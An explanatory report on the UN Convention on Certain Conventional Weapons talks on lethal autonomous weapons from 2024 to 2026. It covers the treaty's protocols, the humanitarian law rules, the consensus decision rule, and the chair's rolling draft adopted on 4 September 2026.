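# The draft text and the September 2026 deadline in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

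## The convention, the expert group and the September 2026 deadline

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. From 2024 to 2026, delegations from the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva to draft provisions on LAWS. On 4 September 2026, the last day of their last session, they adopted a legally non-binding text by consensus, meaning that no participating state formally objected. On 21 November, the CCW's Review Conference extended the work by two years and left open whether the resulting instrument will be legally binding.

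States did not commit to the binding rules that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many governments had sought, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists told the AP that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

### A framework treaty and its protocols

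States negotiated the CCW under UN auspices in 1979 and 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The convention itself deals almost entirely with joining, leaving, meeting and amending, while separate protocols contain the prohibitions on weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes this design as a way to keep the treaty flexible as weapons and conflicts change. There are five protocols, one of them in two versions. The party numbers below come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, last updated in March 2025.

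| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body | 121 |
| II (original) | 1980 | Mines and booby-traps | 96 |
| II (amended) | 1996 | Mines and booby-traps, with stricter rules | 107 |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Explosive remnants of war | 99 |

Protocol IV is the nearest precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons, because states outlawed blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. If the activists' reports are right, autonomous drones have already been used in war, so states can no longer ban them before their first use.

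The counts differ from row to row because states consent to the protocols one at a time. Article 4 of the treaty requires a joining state to accept at least two protocols and lets it add others at any time (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2005). A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent. A protocol on LAWS would thus need only twenty states to take effect, although under the CCW's consensus practice a single state could prevent its adoption. A state that allowed its adoption could still decline to join, as 17 parties to the convention have so far done with the ban on blinding lasers.

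The convention at first covered only wars between states. In 2001 the parties amended Article 1 to extend it to civil wars, where the rules apply to every party to the conflict, including armed groups. Ninety of the 128 parties have accepted that amendment. Riots and other internal disturbances remain outside the treaty, so it does not cover police use of an autonomous weapon against a crowd. The amended article also allows any later protocol to set its own scope, so the drafters of a protocol on LAWS would have to decide which situations it covers.

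The treaty's members, called High Contracting Parties, include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) as well as India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. Iran, North Korea, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Syria are among the states outside it. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed in 1981 or 1982 but never ratified. States that have not joined can still contribute to the talks, as Egypt did with a working paper in 2026.

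### What the expert group can and cannot decide

The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, or GGE, drafted the text. Despite its name, it is a meeting of government delegations, some of which bring lawyers, military officers and engineers. Every High Contracting Party may take part. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may attend and submit papers, but they have no say in the decision. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, has chaired the group since 2024.

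The group's only product is a report, which can include agreed provisions and recommend what the High Contracting Parties should do with them. The group cannot adopt a protocol, extend its own mandate or schedule further sessions. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates before the final session that the focus should stay on substance "until the very end" and that the way forward was for the Review Conference to decide.

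The group kept to that division of labour in its report of September 2026. A few days after the report was adopted, In den Bosch presented it at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group had recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements (the agreed provisions), "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. Endorsement would have given the elements political weight but not legal force, since a CCW protocol binds only the states that notify their consent to it.

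### The law already in force

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons, as the GGE agreed in its first report in 2017. The 2026 provisions are based on a few older IHL rules.

Distinction is the most basic of them. Parties to a conflict must always distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. For example, a drone unit may strike a column of tanks but not the tractors of families fleeing along the same road.

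The rule of proportionality applies to attacks on lawful targets. It forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Levelling an occupied apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would breach it.

The rule on precautions in attack applies to planners and commanders before and during an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the facts change. For example, if a school bus pulls up beside a targeted ammunition truck, the attacker has to wait or abort. The standard wording of the rules on proportionality and precautions is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, a different treaty from the CCW despite the similar name. States that never joined the protocol,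 such as the United States, accept the core of both rules as customary law.

A weapon that picks its target after launch makes all of this harder. A school bus may arrive after the last human decision. To protect it, either the machine must detect the change and respond correctly, or someone must have set limits of time and place tight enough that a bus was unlikely to come. Much of the argument in Geneva has been about how far states must guarantee one or the other.

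The CCW's preamble restates the ban on weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" to combatants. The ban concerns the weapon itself more than the choice of target. The CCW's own example is plastic fragments, which a surgeon cannot find on an X-ray and which put a soldier out of action no more effectively than metal does. The rule limits which weapons an autonomous system may carry, but autonomy otherwise has little bearing here, since a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a machine aimed it.

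The CCW also includes a version of the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under this version, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by principles drawn from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". A government therefore cannot argue that a weapon is lawful just because no treaty mentions it. Opponents of autonomous weapons often invoke the clause, but relying on it alone would be risky because lawyers disagree about whether it can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guide the interpretation of other rules.

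These rules bind states whatever happens in the CCW, so the dispute is over what a new text should add. In March 2026, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the ICRC told the group that restating IHL was not enough. It said the text should also clarify how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and set out additional measures for the particular problems they raise. Russia's delegate took the opposite view at the September preparatory meeting, seeing no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and holding that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria's delegate replied, in effect, that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" was the danger. Austria seems to have the stronger argument on clarity, because "excessive" and "feasible" leave much room for interpretation and courts never rule on most attacks.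 But a group working by consensus may not be able to narrow that room by much.

### Ten years of talks before the mandate

The parties to the CCW first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, the parties replaced these informal meetings with the GGE, which first met in November 2017.

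By 2018 the delegations were debating four options. States could negotiate a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They could issue a political declaration on principles such as human control. They could keep studying how people and machines interact and how existing law applies. Or they could do nothing further, on the view that IHL already suffices. In 2026 Austria was still arguing for a binding instrument, and Russia for no further action.

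The group agreed on eleven principles. It drew up ten in 2018 and added one on the interaction between humans and machines in 2019, when the High Contracting Parties endorsed them. Among other things, the principles provide that IHL continues to apply, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and that developers should assess risks during design and testing. They are not binding, and they leave out what negotiators would need next, such as a definition of the weapons, a standard for human control or a list of prohibited uses.

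Attempts to go further broke down in 2021. The group met three times that year but could not agree even on how to describe its own discussions, so the chair attached a personal summary to the report. The Sixth Review Conference nevertheless let the work continue that December. In a short 2022 report, the group confirmed that a state is responsible for wrongful acts involving such weapons. In its more substantial 2023 report, it concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, train operators adequately, and not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

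### "Without prejudging its nature"

In November 2023 the High Contracting Parties gave the group a more definite task. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of a later meeting quotes the decision in full. Working by consensus, the group was to "formulate" what the decision called "elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". It was also to formulate "other possible measures", take account of the existing protocols as examples, and draw on legal, military and technological expertise.

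Nearly every word of this wording was a compromise. "Formulate" is weaker than "negotiate", the verb that normally opens the way to a treaty. "Elements of an instrument" are materials for an agreement, which a group can finish without reaching one. The phrase about the instrument's nature allowed every camp from 2018 to take part. Governments that wanted a protocol could point to the reference to existing protocols, while those that wanted guidelines, or nothing, could help draft the text without conceding any point of principle.

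The arrangement gave the group time for detailed work. The mandate provided for ten days of meetings a year, which the group split into two five-day sessions, one in March and one in late August or early September. This came to 30 days of formal meetings over 2024, 2025 and 2026, on a subject on which the same states had failed to agree a summary in 2021. In den Bosch added many informal consultations. But the arrangement also let delegations draft for three years without settling whether they were writing law, and that question was still open going into the Review Conference of November 2026.

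### September, November and the Secretary-General's 2026

The September 2026 deadline comes from the 2026 meeting calendar, not the group's 2023 mandate. Under the mandate, the group was to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025", and report to the Seventh Review Conference. Its work continued into 2026. The High Contracting Parties adopted the calendar on 12 November 2025, at a meeting cut to one day after the regional groups had struggled to find a chair. They scheduled the group's last five days of meetings for 31 August to 4 September, a preparatory committee for 7 to 9 September, and the Review Conference for 16 to 20 November.

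4 September was the last day the group could agree on anything under the 2023 mandate. In January the chair was already hoping to finalise the text in time for the November conference and urging delegations not to bring new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. But the date was never a deadline for a treaty, and no weapon became lawful or unlawful when it passed. Failure to agree would not have automatically ended the talks either. The parties had renewed the group's work after a similar failure in 2021 and could have done so again, though with no agreed text to build on and a weaker case for keeping the talks in the CCW.

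The Review Conference, which the parties normally hold every five years, had to decide what would follow. It was due to close on Friday 20 November. That evening the talks were heading into overtime, with Russia among the states stalling, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). They ended on Saturday morning. The new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), a writer at Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

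Guterres's target was separate from both meetings and much more ambitious. In July 2023, in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, he urged states to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument that would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate the rest. He repeated the appeal that October with the president of the ICRC. News reports have sometimes softened it. The Associated Press story of 21 November refers in one place to his hopes for a binding deal in 2026, which matches his appeal, and in another to a 2026 deadline for launching negotiations. Launching negotiations in November would have met that weaker deadline but still missed his original target by years.

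The Secretary-General could not enforce the date. Under the CCW he is the depositary, the official who receives states' notices of consent, and he has no vote or veto in its meetings. The UN General Assembly could only add pressure. In resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it urged the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", a phrase that went further than the mandate. Neither version of the target was met. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and the work he wanted finished by then now runs to 2028.

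## Getting 128 states to consensus

The word "consensus" does not appear in the CCW. Article 8, which governs changes to the treaty, sets a numerical threshold only for calling a conference. A majority of the parties, and at least eighteen of them, must agree to hold one. Delegates "may agree" there on additional protocols, which, in the ICRC's text of the treaty, "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The rule for adopting a protocol on LAWS therefore depends on how states adopted the convention itself in 1980.

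### Where the rule comes from

Negotiators seem to have adopted the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and its first three protocols without a vote. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) lists all four texts and mentions no vote on them. According to Mathews (2001), in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, negotiators took decisions about weapons by consensus, both in the CCW talks and in the diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977 that preceded them. Delegates at the earlier conference could settle other matters by a two-thirds majority, but not decisions about weapons.

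The wording leaves some room for argument. Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on arms negotiations, called it elliptical and said that Article 8 allows for more than one way of reaching an outcome. The article also lets every state represented at a conference on a new protocol take part fully, so a government outside the treaty could arguably claim a say in adopting the protocol. But the parties have long taken "in the same manner" to mean consensus, and a few of them would find it hard to insist on another reading now.

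The expert group (GGE) works under an express consensus rule, while a review conference relies on an indirect treaty clause and on habit. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers back to that clause, having the conference "take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". The group's 2023 mandate, which the United Nations reproduced in the report of the November 2025 meeting, reads: "The Group shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus." An earlier United Nations mandate for the group has the same sentence.

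### What counts as consensus

*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a 2026 paper by UNODA officials Ebo and Prizeman, defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection and counts a request for a vote as an objection. This is less demanding than unanimity, which requires every state to say yes. Under consensus, a delegation can put its disagreement with a paragraph on the record and still let the text through.

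Consensus requires only that no state in the room objects, so states that are silent or absent do not prevent it. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, slightly overstates the requirement when it describes the CCW as a framework in which all 128 parties must agree. The official record of the November 2025 meeting lists 85 parties as taking part, so the other 43 were not there to object.

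Two cases from other UN talks show how much consensus can differ from unanimity. In 2018 a UN conference on small arms adopted its outcome document with no votes against, but not by consensus, because one state had objected to adopting it that way and delegates had voted separately on two paragraphs about ammunition. The reverse happened in July 2025, when the United States let a UN working group on information security adopt its final report by consensus and then dissociated itself from four paragraphs, objecting to references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. Dissociation lets a government avoid blame for blocking a text without committing to the parts it dislikes. Ebo and Prizeman see a risk that states will come to pick which parts of an agreement to accept.

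The chair tests for consensus by presenting the text to the meeting, asking whether anyone objects, and bringing down the gavel if nobody speaks. This takes seconds, but most of the work comes earlier, in private talks with the delegations most likely to object, because a chair who gavels too soon risks a public objection. Parties can also test for consensus in writing. Under a silence procedure, they receive a proposal with a deadline, and any party that does not object by then has consented. They approved the chairperson of their 2025 meeting this way.

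A chair has little power over the result. Under the 2006 draft rules, the president puts questions to the conference and announces its decisions but takes no part in them, and remains "under the authority of the Conference". The clearest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers international weapons sales. At the final negotiating conference in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the text. Some delegations argued that support was overwhelming enough to count as consensus, but the president ruled that it was not. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and it was adopted by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

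### If 98 of 128 parties want a treaty

Suppose that 98 of the CCW's 128 parties want a treaty on autonomous weapons and 30 do not. These figures are hypothetical, not a count of positions at the November 2026 Review Conference. The table is based on the assumption that all parties attend.

| Rule | Needed to adopt | 98 for, 30 against | 98 for, 30 silent | 127 for, 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
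| Simple majority | 65 votes | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Two-thirds majority | 86 votes | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails | Adopted | Fails |

With 98 votes, or about 77 per cent, the supporters have 33 more than a simple majority requires and 12 more than a two-thirds majority requires. Abstentions among the other 30 states would lower both thresholds, because conferences usually count only the states present and voting. If ten of the 30 abstained, a two-thirds majority would take 79 votes instead of 86.

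Under consensus, the size of the majority has no formal weight. A single objection could block the treaty even after supporters had won over 29 of the 30 doubters. Supporters could also succeed without persuading any of the 30, as long as none of them objected. A sensible negotiator therefore spends the last week on the few governments most likely to object. Delegations that will accept almost anything get less attention and tend to resent it.

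Under a majority vote, the supporters could have adopted the text they wanted, but without the 30 objectors as parties, since those states could decline to join the protocol. Under consensus, the supporters can adopt only a text that the objectors will tolerate.

### Where one state can stop the work

A government that dislikes where the talks are heading can block progress before there is a final text, because each meeting must agree on its chair, agenda and rules before it discusses substance. According to the United Nations record, the 2016 Review Conference confirmed its president and adopted its agenda and rules as separate steps at its first plenary meeting. All three passed that day, but a single objection could have blocked any of them.

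The parties may discuss only what is on the agenda. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Russia blocked an agenda item on Protocol III, which covers incendiary weapons (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Reaching Critical Will, 2024). By November 2024 the parties still had no regular slot to discuss that protocol, although nine states had jointly asked for one. Reaching Critical Will reported in 2022 that Russia and Israel had repeatedly rejected even minimal proposals for such talks. In March 2022, just after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia also delayed the start of the expert group's formal work in a dispute over the group's agenda.

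Most disputes over the rules have been about observers. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the condition that non-governmental organisations could attend official plenary meetings and submit papers, but could each speak only once, informally, after states had finished with every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that the chapter on observers was vague and that some observers had politicised earlier meetings. Austria replied that delegations could already deal with a political speech by raising a point of order. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so drastically. The United States and Ukraine were also among the states that rejected the proposal.

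Under the existing rules, at least in the 2006 draft, campaigners could attend public meetings but could address a plenary only if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved.

After several hours behind closed doors, the chair reported that states could not confirm the rules. The meeting went ahead informally, so delegates could speak but the discussion had no official standing. It had lost most of its first day, as had the meeting of November 2023. Russia's tactics in those two years delayed the meetings and made them less open, but had less effect on decisions. The parties still settled the dates and the regional group that would provide the chair for 2025, and the GGE kept its sessions. In 2023 they also agreed the group's new mandate, though Reaching Critical Will complained that civil society could not follow those discussions.

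Once a meeting is under way, delegations can object to individual paragraphs. Acheson's *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* describes the last day of the 2021 Review Conference, when the Russian delegation answered one proposal after another with "our position has not changed". The drafters removed a reference to the humanitarian harm that cluster munitions cause and a plan for three days of talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines (mostly anti-vehicle mines). Acheson directs Reaching Critical Will and is not neutral, but Human Rights Watch (2021) also concluded that a few countries had prevented progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at the conference.

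In the GGE, a state can win such a dispute without making a formal objection. During the 2024 sessions, Panama's delegate complained that a new draft had dropped terms such as "human intervention", although most delegations supported them. According to Reaching Critical Will, the delegate argued that the search for a middle ground was no excuse for favouring "one very small group of states". The chair had a reason to favour that group, because its members could block the report, while the majority was unlikely to block it over a missing phrase.

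The report is the next place where a state can object. The group failed at this stage in 2021, and in 2022 delegations again argued over the wording until the draft no longer reflected what most participants wanted. A state can then object to renewing the mandate, which would leave the group with no authority to meet again, however much it has agreed. Disputes arose at several of these points within a week at the Review Conference of November 2026, where Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings before the parties agreed a new mandate.

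Unusually, nobody appears to have objected to anything at the annual meeting of November 2025. That September, three regional groups told the secretariat that they had no candidate for the chair. On 17 October the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, nominated Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda. It did so on the understanding that the meeting would last one day, hold no general debate and take only administrative decisions. The meeting, on 12 November, lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025).

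Delegations submitted nineteen written papers. One contained a joint statement that Brazil had delivered in September on behalf of 42 states. In it, the states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the chair's working draft, but nobody debated the statement. The Eastern European group gave up its turn to nominate a president for the 2026 Review Conference, and the post eventually went to Julien Thoeni, a Swiss diplomat.

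Varella was not surprised by the shortage of volunteers after years of procedural obstruction. This explanation is plausible but is an inference, and the official report also repeats a call for parties to pay what they owe. If Varella is right, the consensus rule can do damage even when nobody invokes it, because few ambassadors want to take on the meetings.

### Two protocols that failed at the end

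Obstruction over agendas and observers can make it look as though better manners would solve the problem. Two protocols failed for reasons of substance.

In 2006 the Third Review Conference could not agree on a protocol about mines other than anti-personnel mines. Austria's delegate, Wolfgang Petritsch, regretted the failure "after five years of intensive work", according to the United Nations summary record. In 2021 the drafters could not keep three days of discussion on these same mines. Governments disagreed about the mines themselves, and still do. At the 2024 meeting Greece called them legitimate and necessary for its defence, and Russia also defended them.

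The proposed protocol on cluster munitions failed in 2011 in almost the opposite way. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and many of the bomblets don't explode until a civilian disturbs them. When the CCW's Fourth Review Conference met in November 2011, a treaty from outside the CCW already banned the weapons for the states that had joined it. The United States and other large holders of cluster munitions wanted a weaker CCW protocol that would have outlawed those made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones under conditions. About fifty states, including Austria, Mexico and Norway, refused because they argued that the protocol would legitimize weapons they had banned.

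In 2011 the governments that wanted the strictest rules blocked the text, and the major military powers lost. Consensus favours whichever states can most comfortably live without an agreement, so the common criticism that it is a weapon of the militarised minority is not quite accurate. In 2011 those states were the ones that already had a better treaty, while in the talks on autonomous weapons they are the ones that are developing the weapons and think existing law is enough.

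### Whether the major powers are worth the price

The main argument for consensus is that it helps keep the countries that build weapons in the talks. Their governments are more willing to discuss limits when they know they can't be outvoted, and rules they helped write are more likely to bind their armies. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all attended even the half-hour meeting of 2025. At the 2024 meeting, all of them but Russia, along with France, the United Kingdom and others, called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate forum for autonomous weapons.

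Jean Pictet, then vice-president of the ICRC, made a similar argument in 1976, during the talks that led to the CCW. According to Mathews, Pictet preferred modest results that everyone accepted to projects that looked "dazzling on paper" and achieved nothing on the battlefield.

The best evidence for that view is Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers that the First Review Conference adopted by consensus in October 1995. The ban mattered because several countries had been developing such lasers and, according to Mathews, some had gone into production. All five powers have since joined the protocol. None of them has joined the separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which other states made without them.

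The same conference also provides the best evidence on the other side. Its most prominent subject was anti-personnel mines. About twenty states wanted a total ban at the start, and forty did by the end. Several major military powers were willing to tighten the existing rules but not to give up the weapon. Between these groups, some governments favoured a ban but settled for stricter rules because they saw that a ban could not get consensus. Even the stricter rules took two extra sessions, one in January 1996 and one in April and May. The delegates and the decision rule were much the same as for blinding lasers, which the conference did ban. Armies already relied on mines in large numbers, but nobody had yet used blinding lasers in battle.

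This comparison is discouraging for the talks on autonomous weapons, because armies increasingly want these weapons. If the pattern of 1995 and 1996 holds, consensus can produce rules on using them sooner than a prohibition that would require a major power to give up something it values.

Consensus also improves the chance that the states with the weapons will sign a treaty, but it does not make them sign or comply. Both superpowers accepted the 1980 convention during the negotiations, yet it was largely neglected for a decade and had 29 parties at the end of 1991. The United States ratified it only in the run-up to the First Review Conference. Mathews blames the treaty's failure to curb landmines in the 1980s partly on this slow acceptance and partly on states that did not respect its provisions. At the 2024 meeting, 46 states expressed deep concern at reports that Russia was breaching its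 CCW obligations in Ukraine. Russia said that it respected the amended protocol on mines.

The least willing state has often set the content, as with the mine rules of 1996 and the deletions of 2021, but a lone objector has less power than critics suggest. A delegation that blocks everything takes the public blame and risks driving the others to another forum, as happened with mines and cluster munitions. In September 2026 the GGE adopted a text after last-minute bargaining, so sceptics do sometimes prefer an agreement they can shape to none.

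The delegation that breaks consensus is not always the only one opposed. Ebo and Prizeman observe that other governments can hide behind it. Russia appears repeatedly in accounts of CCW deadlocks, most of them by campaigners, but the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to Reuters. A vote would show how many states were on each side.

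In 2024, Brazil's delegate said that the presence of all the major stakeholders is an unequivocal advantage of the GGE, but not "an absolute value", and that it should not excuse indefinite delay. How much delay is acceptable depends on what it is likely to produce. Waiting two or three more years would be worthwhile for limits that the United States, Russia and China accepted and observed, but not for another restatement of existing law.

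Some critics would abandon consensus. Human Rights Watch (2022) called for a separate treaty process with a clear deadline and majority votes on both procedure and substance. More modestly, Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states keep consensus for substantive outcomes but consider dropping it for procedure. That would have prevented much of the trouble over agendas and observers since 2021 without forcing any government to accept a rule about its weapons.

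There is some evidence that states can keep deciding by consensus even when they have the right to vote. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority after a 48-hour delay, but they have never done so. The parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons may also vote, but they took every decision at their first three meetings by consensus. When a vote is possible, a lone objector has to consider that the others may call one and outvote it.

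The CCW's parties could adopt such a rule. The 2006 draft let a conference amend its rules of procedure by a simple decision, on the recommendation of its steering committee. But that decision would need consensus, so Russia would have to agree to give up the blocking power it used in 2024.

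## Drafting the text, from the first draft to adoption on 4 September 2026

In den Bosch could not change the consensus rule, so he needed a way of drafting that would bring out objections while there was still time to deal with them. He gave the delegations a complete draft and kept revising it for two years. Diplomats call such a draft a rolling text.

### One draft, many revisions

The chair, In den Bosch, had more time than his predecessors because the group had its first three-year mandate, according to a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands. Delegations put forward proposals at the first session of 2024, and at the second session that year he suggested a draft of his own. In the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, he described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work. Because the draft came from the chair, a government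 could accept wording from it without appearing to give in to a rival.

Until June 2026 the draft had five parts, known as boxes. Box I described the weapons, Box II restated existing law, and Box III set out rules specific to LAWS. Box IV covered ways to reduce risks, such as testing and training, and Box V covered responsibility and accountability. The chair could reopen one box without reopening the other four.

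*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that In den Bosch moved the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from Box II to Box III in the version of 18 December 2025. This changed the substance of the text because Box II covered what the law already requires, and whether the law already requires human control was one of the main disputes.

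Where he could, In den Bosch borrowed wording that states had accepted elsewhere, but this did not always work. The December version would have let states develop and acquire prohibited systems for training and for work on countermeasures. He told observers he had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and some replied that he had left out the reporting duties that go with it there. They also distinguished an exception to a new ban from permission to keep weapons that IHL already prohibits.

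The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens "with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore accept a compromise on one paragraph in March and withdraw its acceptance in September if it lost on another. This made early compromise less risky, since no concession was final. It also meant that a paragraph that had stood for two years was as open to challenge on the last night as a new one.

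Much of the bargaining took place in informal consultations, which leave no public record. In den Bosch held separate consultations with the parties and with observers. The main versions of the text appear below, with dates from Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* and from UNODA's page on the 2026 sessions.

| Date | Document | Place in the process |
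|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | Rolling text | Starting point for the 2025 sessions |
| 12 May 2025 | Rolling text | Revision after the March 2025 session |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Starting point for the March 2026 session |
| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text | First version without boxes |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | Contains the 5 June text |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft final report | Contains the chair's changes from the last week |
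| 4 September 2026 | Final report | Adopted by consensus |

In den Bosch also issued many partial revisions. During the March 2025 session he rewrote three boxes in two days. In September 2025 he issued three papers in three days on how to describe the weapons and their critical functions, but the question stayed open for another year.

### March 2026 and the chair's call for urgency

The session of 2 to 6 March 2026 was the second to last. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report from its second day, says In den Bosch feared that the talks would be "overtaken by technological developments". "If we wait then it almost gets to a stage where you're too late," he said. He said that Guterres's deadline for a binding instrument would be missed, and that it lay outside the group's remit anyway. He also warned that without agreement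 some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere. That warning was probably meant for the governments that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW but did not want new rules.

Belgium's delegate gave a more practical reason to hurry. He said commanders want predictable and controllable effects because they will have to answer for what these weapons do, and developers want guidance on their legal risks. He thought a forum with too little politics could become a "debating club".

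Delegates read through the whole December version from Monday to Wednesday (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). On Wednesday night the chair circulated new versions of Boxes I, II and III. Delegates spent Thursday morning on Box I, and Thursday afternoon and Friday morning on Box III.

In den Bosch described the state of each box at the close of the session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts with occasional errors. He thought Box I was close to a compromise and that Boxes II and V had broad support but not consensus. Delegations had suggested changes to Box IV, which he wanted to revise together with Box III. On Box III, he said only that he now had "a range of converging ideas" about human involvement.

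Box III was the most contentious because of the words "human control". The United States would not accept them and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations answered that this was too weak to protect civilians. Some opponents of the term "control" argued that existing IHL texts do not contain it. Pakistan's delegate thought this was the wrong test, and that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century. The American objection was reasonable if the text was only meant to restate existing law, but much weaker if the text was meant to add to it.

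Varella links the American position to a dispute a few weeks earlier between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. The department had pressed Anthropic to loosen its terms of use, which barred the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk. The timing suggests a connection, but the objection can be explained without the dispute. Israel had also objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" in earlier discussions, arguing that readers could take it to require ongoing human control while a system operates.

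The delegates also disagreed about where in the report the elements should go. In den Bosch offered to put them in the conclusions or in an annex, like the one for the 2019 guiding principles. Pakistan and Brazil preferred an annex, which they thought would preserve the elements as a separate text. Austria leaned the same way, while France could accept either. Russia wanted the elements in the conclusions, without subsections. Governments that hoped to turn the elements into a treaty had good reason to prefer an annex, which they could easily separate from the report. The July draft put the elements in the conclusions but gave them their own subsection.

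In den Bosch refused to discuss what would happen after September and planned no recommendations on it. He did not give tactical reasons, but an obvious one was that discussing the next mandate, the most contested question of all, would have let delegations trade paragraphs for it and taken time from the text. Russia's delegate agreed with him and said that a report without recommendations would "really not be a tragedy". Pakistan hoped for clear recommendations if the group could agree on them. In the end the report included recommendations, but the one on future work left the matter to the Review Conference.

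Pakistan's delegate also recalled that the 2023 session had ended with the chair asking delegates, at one or two in the morning, whether they could live with one passage after another. The group "ended up deleting almost everything from the report", he said, and he wanted to avoid a repeat. Belgium's delegate shared this worry and spoke of a deleting spree in the name of consensus. In den Bosch replied that he would personally see it as a failure if the group could only report a good discussion. He told the delegates that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and that they had "only five more days and nights, perhaps".

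### What 42 states, and later 76, endorsed

By the end of that week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft had risen from over forty to over seventy. The first figure comes from a statement that Brazil's delegate read out on the last day of the September 2025 session. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 parties to the CCW, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, and three observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand). The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom did not join it.

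The 42 states said that the draft "remains a work in progress" but was already sufficient to fulfil the group's mandate and serve as a basis for negotiations. They were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", but did not endorse every paragraph or commit to talks elsewhere. They referred to "an instrument" without saying that it should be legally binding. On 1 September 2026 Bangladesh's delegate described an updated version of the statement as a call for immediate negotiations on a legally binding instrument, although its wording did not go that far.

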